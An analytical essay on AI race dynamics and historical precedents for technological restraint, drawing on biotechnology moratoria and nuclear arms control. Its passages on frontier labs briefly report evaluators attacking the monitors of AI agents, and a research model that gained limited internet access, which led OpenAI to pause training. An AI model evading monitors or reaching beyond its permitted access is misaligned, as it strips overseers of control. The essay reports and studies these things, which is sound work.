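In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from viruses that might cause cancer. The halt was voluntary, so any competent laboratory could have ignored it, but it held until February 1975. Scientists meeting that month at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments.

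The scientists paused particular experiments for about seven months but did not give up the technology. It had commercial value, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the halt. But a short delay to a few experiments did not threaten anyone's chance to profit later. The military record is less encouraging, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly used genetic engineering in a large weapons programme.

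Human reproductive cloning would create a baby with the same genes as an existing person. It became a realistic prospect in 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Many countries banned it, but the United States never did so federally, and a fertility clinic could have looked for a country without a ban. A company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 to have produced a cloned baby, but never provided evidence.

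People gave up little by not cloning babies. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so the method was unsafe for humans, and most people who wanted children had other options. A clinic might have made some money, but a cloned child offers a state no military advantage. Restraint has lasted even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by the same general method in 2018.

Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. It could prevent some inherited diseases, so forgoing it means giving up more, although parents who risk passing on a disease can often have their embryos screened instead. An international summit in 2015 called it irresponsible to proceed until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed, conditions much like those in the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced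 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting edited or cloned embryos a crime.

He Jiankui's experiment shows that one person can break a norm, but it did not start a race. Other laboratories had no reason to fear falling behind him, and could condemn the work without losing anything. Commercial interest has since grown, and by late 2025 an American start-up called Preventive had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, so this restraint may become harder to maintain.

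The rewards for defecting are greater in AI than in these biological cases. Frontier developers earn billions of dollars from better models, and governments expect AI to help them in war. If one developer continues while the others stop, it may gain customers or power at their expense, which gives the others a reason to resume. Cloning a child would not have put rivals under the same pressure. The biological cases therefore show that people don't always build whatever they can, but they are weak evidence that rivals would give up something as valuable as frontier AI.

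AI is easier to restrain in one respect: frontier systems need large data centres, so possible defectors are fewer and easier to find, at least for now. Recombinant DNA experiments needed only an ordinary laboratory, and He Jiankui needed a small team and some willing couples. The recombinant DNA halt is also the closest of the three cases to a short pause in AI, since scientists stopped specific work, wrote rules and resumed. It offers less support for a halt lasting decades.

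### Eventually, or just as soon

Even if humanity will eventually build superintelligence, a halt by the United States could still delay it. Suppose American developers are 24 months from superintelligence and Chinese developers are nine months behind them. If the United States halts and Chinese developers progress at the pace the Americans had kept, superintelligence arrives in 33 months instead of 24. If Chinese developers slow to two-thirds of that pace once they reach the point where the Americans stopped, because they have nobody left to learn from, it arrives in 45 months, a delay of 21 months.

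If one American company halted, the delay would be much shorter than if the whole United States did, because the company's domestic rivals are close behind. The claim "It will be built just as soon without us" is therefore close to true for a company, but probably false for the country.

The inevitability argument needs this stronger claim to show that abstaining achieves nothing. If powerful AI is merely certain to come eventually, abstaining delays it, and the choice is between that delay and a more careful developer. In the earlier worked example, the careless developer ran a 20 per cent risk and the careful one 10 per cent. If the United States were the careful developer and certain to come first, abstaining would be as good as building only if the resulting 21-month delay halved China's risk. That might happen if the two countries used the time to solve safety problems or reach an agreement,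 but it is unlikely if China carried on as before.

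## Whether leading has made AI safer or only faster

Even if a rival would build powerful AI anyway, a careful developer makes AI safer only if its precautions remove more risk than it adds by speeding up everyone's work. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious test cases, because all three had founders who worried about where AI was heading. Rivals have copied some of their safety practices, but the three companies have also pushed one another to move faster.

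### How written safety frameworks spread

In a safety framework, a developer states which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards must be in place before it trains or releases such a model. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and called it a responsible scaling policy. METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic components of such policies a week later. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. By February 2025, METR's list of companies with published frameworks also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati firm G42.

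This order fits Amodei's idea of a race to the top, but governments were also pressing companies to publish frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to do so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and several published theirs in the last few days before it. Anthropic probably made that promise easier to obtain, because officials could point to a document that a competitor had already adopted while staying in business.

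A framework is easy to copy, though, and it restrains a company only if the company's assessments of its own models are sound. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

### Outside evaluators, from Anthropic to OpenAI

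Letting outsiders check such assessments demands more of a developer than publishing a framework. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

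Anthropic gave METR access in stages. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

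Embedded evaluators came next. In September both Amodei and Altman had promised them "employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on publication |
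|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

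EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) report the terms at Anthropic. Apollo Research and Transluce describe their own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

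Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that the industry does not yet have standards for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

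Because of the restrictions on conversations, Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. METR's assignment at OpenAI looks more substantial. METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, and look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed.

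Mowshowitz treats Altman's September pledge as a response to Anthropic's, and the timing supports him. But OpenAI was already under pressure over the Hugging Face incident, and it presented the November programme as keeping a promise in the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. Anthropic's example seems to have prompted Altman's pledge within hours and, two months later, a weaker version of the practice at OpenAI. Even the weaker version is an improvement on testing finished models, and no law required it.

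### Speed that companies gave up

A careful leader should also sometimes go slower than it could. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In one fairly well documented early case, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The delay kept Anthropic from starting the chatbot race itself. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after OpenAI's ChatGPT had come out, and explained that the gap between Claude and what the public already had was now smaller.

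OpenAI slowed some of its work in 2026. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

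These decisions show that a company near the front will accept delays of weeks. They are weaker evidence of a race to the top, because the September pause and the shelved release followed problems with OpenAI's own models. A company that cared only about its reputation might also have stopped after a model got onto the internet. OpenAI also did not fall far behind, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November and ranked second in the world.

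### Three foundings, three competitors

DeepMind began in London in 2010. One of its founders, Shane Legg, already considered AI a grave danger to humanity. Google bought the company in 2014. Altman and Musk, fearing Google's lead, then started OpenAI, which they announced in December 2015. In 2021 a group of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic. Neither newcomer displaced the company it distrusted, so the number of competitors had grown from one to three by 2021, whereas the argument for building AI carefully assumes that a careful developer will take a careless one's place.

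A new laboratory does little to speed up the others until it produces something they want to match. In 2020, OpenAI researchers, several of whom later founded Anthropic, found that language models improved predictably with more data and compute. They then demonstrated this with GPT-3, which gave every rival with enough money a clear method to follow.

ChatGPT had a more obvious effect. Google's management reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of its launch in November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the following February and merged its two main AI labs in April. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that report is right, Anthropic's work sped up ChatGPT's release even while Anthropic was holding back Claude.

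ChatGPT also depended on a method that safety researchers had helped to invent. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of which behaviour was better. Developers later used it to make language models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. This made the models safer, but it also sped up the race by turning an awkward text predictor into something hundreds of millions of people wanted to use.

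Commercial success can speed up AI development, because revenue pays for compute. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. But some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI or Google, so its revenue overstates how much money it brought into the field.

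### Promises that competition weakened

Competition has also changed what careful developers promise. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Among other conditions, OpenAI would have to announce any such change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

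In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its original commitment to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. According to TIME, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

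Both changes follow from the inevitability argument, because a company that justified joining the race by arguing that abstaining alone achieves nothing will struggle to keep a promise to stop alone. OpenAI's clause could cause a race to the bottom, since the other developers could relax their safety requirements once the least careful one released its system.

### How fast Anthropic is moving

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside estimate of how fast Anthropic, a safety-minded leader, is improving its models. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic apart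 from free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

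The speed-up is much easier to see in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Transluce could not publish that kind of finding under its agreement with OpenAI.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI is multiplying the pace by roughly 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same figure, which surprised them. They now all expect that in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company will be better off with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers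 working without AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. But it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. That is a reasonable concern, but withholding the evidence also protects any trade secrets it contains.

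Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so nothing suggests the answer was embarrassing. But the usual defence of a careful leader is that it uses some of its advantage for safety, and this check would have measured whether Anthropic does.

The assessment concerned one of the warning signs in Anthropic's safety policy, a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the difference to AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as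 Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In early November Anthropic warned prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed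 in current ones.

METR may not have caused the change in Anthropic's wording, which had begun before METR published. Anthropic had also published a figure before METR did. Mowshowitz cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from the document Anthropic released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times from the document for a Haiku model. METR's access let the public compare the company's estimate with an outside one, which is a gain for safety, but it did not by itself slow the company down.

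### The world without these companies

Nobody can observe what would have happened if DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had never started. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had the money and chips to scale it up. Defenders of the three companies argue that someone would have scaled it up eventually, and perhaps more abruptly. With cheaper and more plentiful chips later on, developers could have made the sudden jump that critics of a long halt fear, possibly with no leading developer that took catastrophe seriously.

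That argument is weaker because the chips are partly a result of the race. ChatGPT set off enormous investment in AI hardware, so a later start might also have meant fewer chips at the outset. People who expect to solve alignment by studying real models will tend to welcome the early start anyway, while those who think the problem needs years of theory first will mostly regret the lost time.

The evidence that leading has made developers hurry is somewhat firmer than the evidence that it has made AI safer. Reporters have traced how particular releases prompted others. The practices that spread have mainly improved what outsiders know about the companies, and it is unclear how much they have reduced the danger. In the earlier worked example, entering the race lowered the total risk only if the added hurry raised every risk by less than a quarter. If the careful developer's example also cut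 its rival's risk from 20 to 16 per cent, that limit rose to about 47 per cent. Nobody knows whether the three companies are within either limit.

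## When and why nuclear powers agreed to limits

If competition weakens even careful developers' promises, stronger limits will have to come from agreements. People usually cite the history of the atomic bomb as evidence that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, and the first treaty to restrict nuclear testing worldwide was signed almost 18 years later, on 5 August 1963.

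Scientists proposed limits on nuclear weapons before anyone had tested a bomb, and the United Nations was discussing a detailed plan ten months after Hiroshima. These dates complicate the claim that limits are negotiated only after a threat is concrete. Negotiation began soon after the danger became visible, but agreement took much longer.

### Bohr's meetings with Churchill and Roosevelt

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped to Britain in the autumn of 1943 and learned how far the Manhattan Project had got. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, described Bohr's response in lectures printed in The New York Review of Books. Bohr was certain the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war, and expected an arms race. He wanted Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, to talk to Stalin before the bomb was ready.

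Bohr (1950), in *Bohr Letter to UN*, proposes offering cooperation in science and industry in exchange for an "open world", where no country could keep secrets that threatened the others. He quotes his memorandum of March 1945, in which he wrote that every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, would have to be open to international control, and that a standing committee of experts would recommend changes to the controls as the technology developed.

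Bohr thought the approach had to come early. He warned in the same memorandum that once preparations for a race were far advanced, an offer would look like coercion, "in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce".

Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, for half the promised hour. johnw's *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons* reports that Bohr's son Aage, who was there, recalled Churchill lecturing them "like schoolboys". Roosevelt gave Bohr an hour and a half on 26 August and seemed taken with his ideas. But in September Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and initialled a note rejecting the suggestion that the world be told about the atomic bomb project with a view to international control. The copy that Churchill later sent to the American secretary of war records that the suggestion "is not accepted". A fuller text, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*,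 also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities.

Oppenheimer thought Roosevelt and Churchill had misunderstood Bohr's proposal, since Bohr wanted a private talk with Stalin, not a public announcement. Stalin already knew about the project from Soviet spies and had started a small programme of his own. Secrecy therefore protected little, and Roosevelt and Churchill lost whatever trust an early approach might have earned.

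They had warnings from their own side. On 30 September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised that the lead would last no more than three or four years (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*), and it lasted four.

In 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill refused to open talks about a weapon they hoped to have first. No Soviet official ever heard Bohr's offer, so we cannot tell from the events of that year whether an agreement was possible before the bomb was built.

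### The Franck Report

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory wanted to make the danger plain without a disaster. In June 1945, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed exploding the first bomb in a desert or on a barren island in front of United Nations representatives. America could then say that it had such a weapon, had not used it and was ready to give it up if other countries joined in supervising it.

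The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not an international agreement on nuclear weapons was possible. If an agreement was possible, the attack could destroy the trust needed to reach it, because few countries would believe that a nation which had secretly built the bomb and suddenly used it wanted to abolish it. If an agreement was unlikely, the report argued, the United States should not even demonstrate the bomb, because the arms race would begin in earnest by the following morning, and a delay would let America extend its lead.

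The scientists suggested rationing uranium ore as one control, so that no country had enough to make explosives. This would have been simple to supervise, but it would also have ruled out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could mine freely while inspectors accounted for every pound. The scientists wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" in either case.

A panel of senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer, answered that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war. On 21 June the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan without warning. Carnegie Endowment (2005) finds that neither group seriously considered the report's ideas on international control. Oppenheimer remembered a little more interest. He said that the panel recommended talking to America's allies before a firm decision on using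 the bomb, and that the committee agreed to raise the subject at the Potsdam conference in July. There Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to Stalin, who wished him luck with it.

Officials decided against demonstrating the atomic bomb on an empty island, mainly because they wanted to end the war quickly, so nobody knows whether a demonstration would have frightened governments enough to negotiate limits.

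### Stimson's direct offer

Five weeks after Hiroshima, the secretary of war proposed something close to Bohr's approach. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) asked the president to take the proposal directly to the Soviet Union, after talking to the British. The three countries would stop making and improving bombs, and the United States would impound the few it had. None of the three would use a bomb unless all agreed. They would also share the civilian benefits of atomic energy, and other countries could join later.

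Stimson had changed his mind. In July he had wanted to go slowly until the Soviet Union became freer, and to use the American head start to encourage that. He now thought that demanding internal reforms would only cause resentment, and that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious and drive them to build their own faster. He accepted that an early approach might help them get a bomb a little sooner, but he cared less about whether they took four years or twenty than about whether they would cooperate once they had it.

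Stimson's memorandum included no inspection system. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August, and if he had agreed to stop and then cheated, the Americans would have had few ways of finding out before his first test. But the United States would have risked little by stopping for a year or two, since it would have kept its bombs, factories and experts.

Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy, told Truman he was "in thorough agreement" (Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). But Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred Bush's plan for negotiations among many countries at the United Nations. According to OSTI, the US energy department's scientific information office, this route appealed to Byrnes because it let him put off substantive talks with the Soviets. Stimson had warned against this approach because he doubted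 that Moscow would take a proposal seriously if it came out of a loose debate among small nations.

### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

American officials then had to work out what international control would involve. A panel led by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading physicist, reported to Under-Secretary of State Dean Acheson in March 1946. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the panel unanimously concluded that inspection alone would fail to enforce a ban on atomic weapons, which was the first approach it had considered.

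The panel's main reason was that making fuel for peaceful reactors and making explosives for bombs involve much the same steps. A country could therefore do most of the work legally, and only its good faith would keep it from going further. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the people they inspected, because they couldn't look for a process they had never heard of. But the panel thought few able scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen. One type of uranium plant alone might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual workers as well as instruments. Suspicion would grow on all sides, and a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to cheat too.

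The panel proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and the plants that could make explosives, and would do its own research to stay ahead of anyone who cheated. Inspection would be much easier because inspectors would only have to find out whether a national plant existed, not decide what it was for.

The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. A government could seize the plants on its territory, but everyone would know at once, and other countries could respond using the plants on theirs. The plan was meant to give a long warning before any atomic attack, and the panel did not claim that bombs could never return.

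*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* left the order of the steps to negotiation. The Authority would first survey and control uranium. American bombs and factories would stay in the United States during the early stages, and the report pointed out that this would leave America in a favourable position if the plan broke down. This reassured Washington more than Moscow.

### Who would go first

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and added penalties. The five great powers could veto action by the UN Security Council, but Baruch wanted no veto to protect a country that broke the agreement. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long debate. The United States would wait until the system was working before it stopped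 making bombs and disposed of those it had.

The automatic punishments went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended, according to Carnegie Endowment (2005). Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic". The Soviet Union could expect to lose most UN votes in 1946, so without a veto it would have been accepting punishment by a majority friendly to Washington.

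Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first sign a treaty outlawing atomic weapons, then destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations. He insisted on keeping the veto "in any circumstances" (N.Z. Press Association, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*). In July he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that no inspection could guarantee peace (*Atomic Energy*).

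Either order would have left one side exposed during the transition. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. In mid-1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

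The Soviet government shifted its position slightly. In the autumn a Soviet scientific adviser complained that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies, though they would have belonged to the Security Council system, where he had a veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

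The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's cables to suggest that he followed the talks closely but did not necessarily want them to succeed. Criticising the American plan while offering an alternative helped him deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. According to OSTI, the United States refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls because it was demobilising quickly and saw Soviet troops in Europe as a threat.

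Even without the quarrel over the veto, the two governments would probably have failed to agree, because one of them had to give up an advantage first and neither trusted the other enough to do it.

### A hydrogen bomb that nobody had tested

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. American officials then had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off a much larger one. The weapon was still theoretical, so the two countries could have agreed not to build it without giving anything up.

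In October the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing one within five years. They expected it to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, with no limit on its size except what a plane or ship could carry. The same report called for more work on small atomic bombs for the battlefield, so the members were not against nuclear weapons in general.

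Six of the eight committee members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the hydrogen bomb. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to make the same pledge. Their proposal needed no inspectors. According to the committee's report, nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one. Other countries would probably detect the explosion, so if the Soviets cheated, the United States could still respond with its stock of atomic bombs.

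Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue in January 1950 without approaching Moscow. A later article in The New York Review of Books finds no evidence of hesitation on the Soviet side, where scientists knew about the idea from their own research and from the spy Klaus Fuchs. An American pledge alone therefore probably would not have stopped them.

The idea of a limit came up again in 1952, with the first full test of a hydrogen bomb due on 1 November. The State Department had asked five consultants to consider disarmament. Its *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among them. The panel suggested seeking an agreement with Moscow not to test hydrogen bombs, and postponing the American test to make that possible. After the test, the Soviets would know that the bomb worked and feel they had to match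 it. They might also learn something about its design from the debris.

Postponing the test would have delayed the Americans somewhat, but the device was far from a usable weapon. It weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months after a successful test to add hydrogen bombs to the stockpile. Opponents of a delay feared that the Soviets would use it to catch up. The test went ahead on schedule, three days before a presidential election, and released the energy of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

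The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. It might have taken some years longer without the American example. But Soviet scientists were already well advanced in 1952, and a standstill would have required the agreement of Stalin, who lived until March 1953.

### Fallout and the test moratorium

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. General Advisory Committee minutes that seem to refer to the explosion give its yield as 14 megatons, compared with the two to eight that scientists had expected, and mention very serious problems with fallout. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

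People already knew from Hiroshima what the bomb did to an enemy's city, but the Bravo test showed that testing could also harm people who were at peace and far away. In April 1954 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill" on tests, and campaigns against testing grew in many countries as scientists found traces of fallout in food.

The governments took more than four years to respond. In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and worked out how a network of monitoring stations could detect tests. President Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union did too. The United States carried out dozens of tests in the months before that date, and the Soviet Union kept testing until the first days of November. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then all stopped.

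The nuclear powers began their testing moratorium without a treaty or inspectors. It was easy to begin because each government could resume testing when it liked, but none could be sure that the others weren't secretly testing underground. In 1961 President Kennedy asked an Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing how well the United States could detect Soviet tests and what each side would gain from resuming. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September, after a pause of about 34 months, and the United States followed two weeks later. In October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, still the largest ever.

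### Cuba and the agreements of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For nearly two weeks the two countries were closer to nuclear war than at any other time. The United States had almost eight times as many warheads, but American intelligence estimated that even after a successful American first strike, Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans, according to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison.

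The first agreement after the Cuban missile crisis came eight months later, in June 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, important messages had taken hours to arrive. The two governments had little to argue about because the hotline didn't limit either side's weapons or require inspection.

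In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect an explosion from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which had deadlocked negotiators because outsiders could mistake a small explosion for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Once negotiators left underground tests out, the final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

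In August 1962, Britain and America offered the Soviet Union a partial test ban, and it refused. In July 1963, it accepted nearly the same terms. This is good evidence that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made a difference. It is not proof, because Moscow's quarrel with China was also coming into the open, and both superpowers had just finished large series of atmospheric tests.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not slow the arms race. Both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of the later ones underground.

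### Limits on other countries and on missiles

China tested its first bomb in October 1964. By then the superpowers had begun to worry that many more countries would follow, and Kennedy had warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear material, in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. The five countries that had already tested bombs could keep them, but made a vague promise to negotiate disarmament.

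This treaty fits the timing claim less well than the test ban does. Everyone knew what a nuclear weapon could do, but a world with 20 nuclear powers was only a forecast. The United States and the Soviet Union had also agreed in 1967 not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before either had placed any there. Governments could evidently act before a particular danger appeared, at least when they had to sacrifice little. The superpowers gave up nothing they wanted by keeping nuclear weapons out of other countries' hands.

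The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles only in May 1972. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Limits on defences mattered because if one side could stop most of the missiles that survived its own first strike, the other would have to build many more or might feel it had to attack first.

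By then, the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, so a freeze no longer locked in American superiority. Both countries also now had satellites that could count missile silos and submarines under construction without anyone entering the other's territory. The treaties forbade interference with such monitoring.

SALT I did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry, and satellite images could not show the number inside. The United States and the Soviet Union were both learning to put several warheads on one missile. The Soviet stockpile therefore grew from about 14,500 warheads in 1972 to about 40,000 in 1986, despite agreements meant to restrain the arms race.

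### How long each limit took

For each agreement, the table shows how long after the most relevant shock it was reached. The American warhead totals are rounded from declassified government figures, and the Soviet totals are later estimates by American researchers.

| Event | Time since the shock | Years since Hiroshima | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
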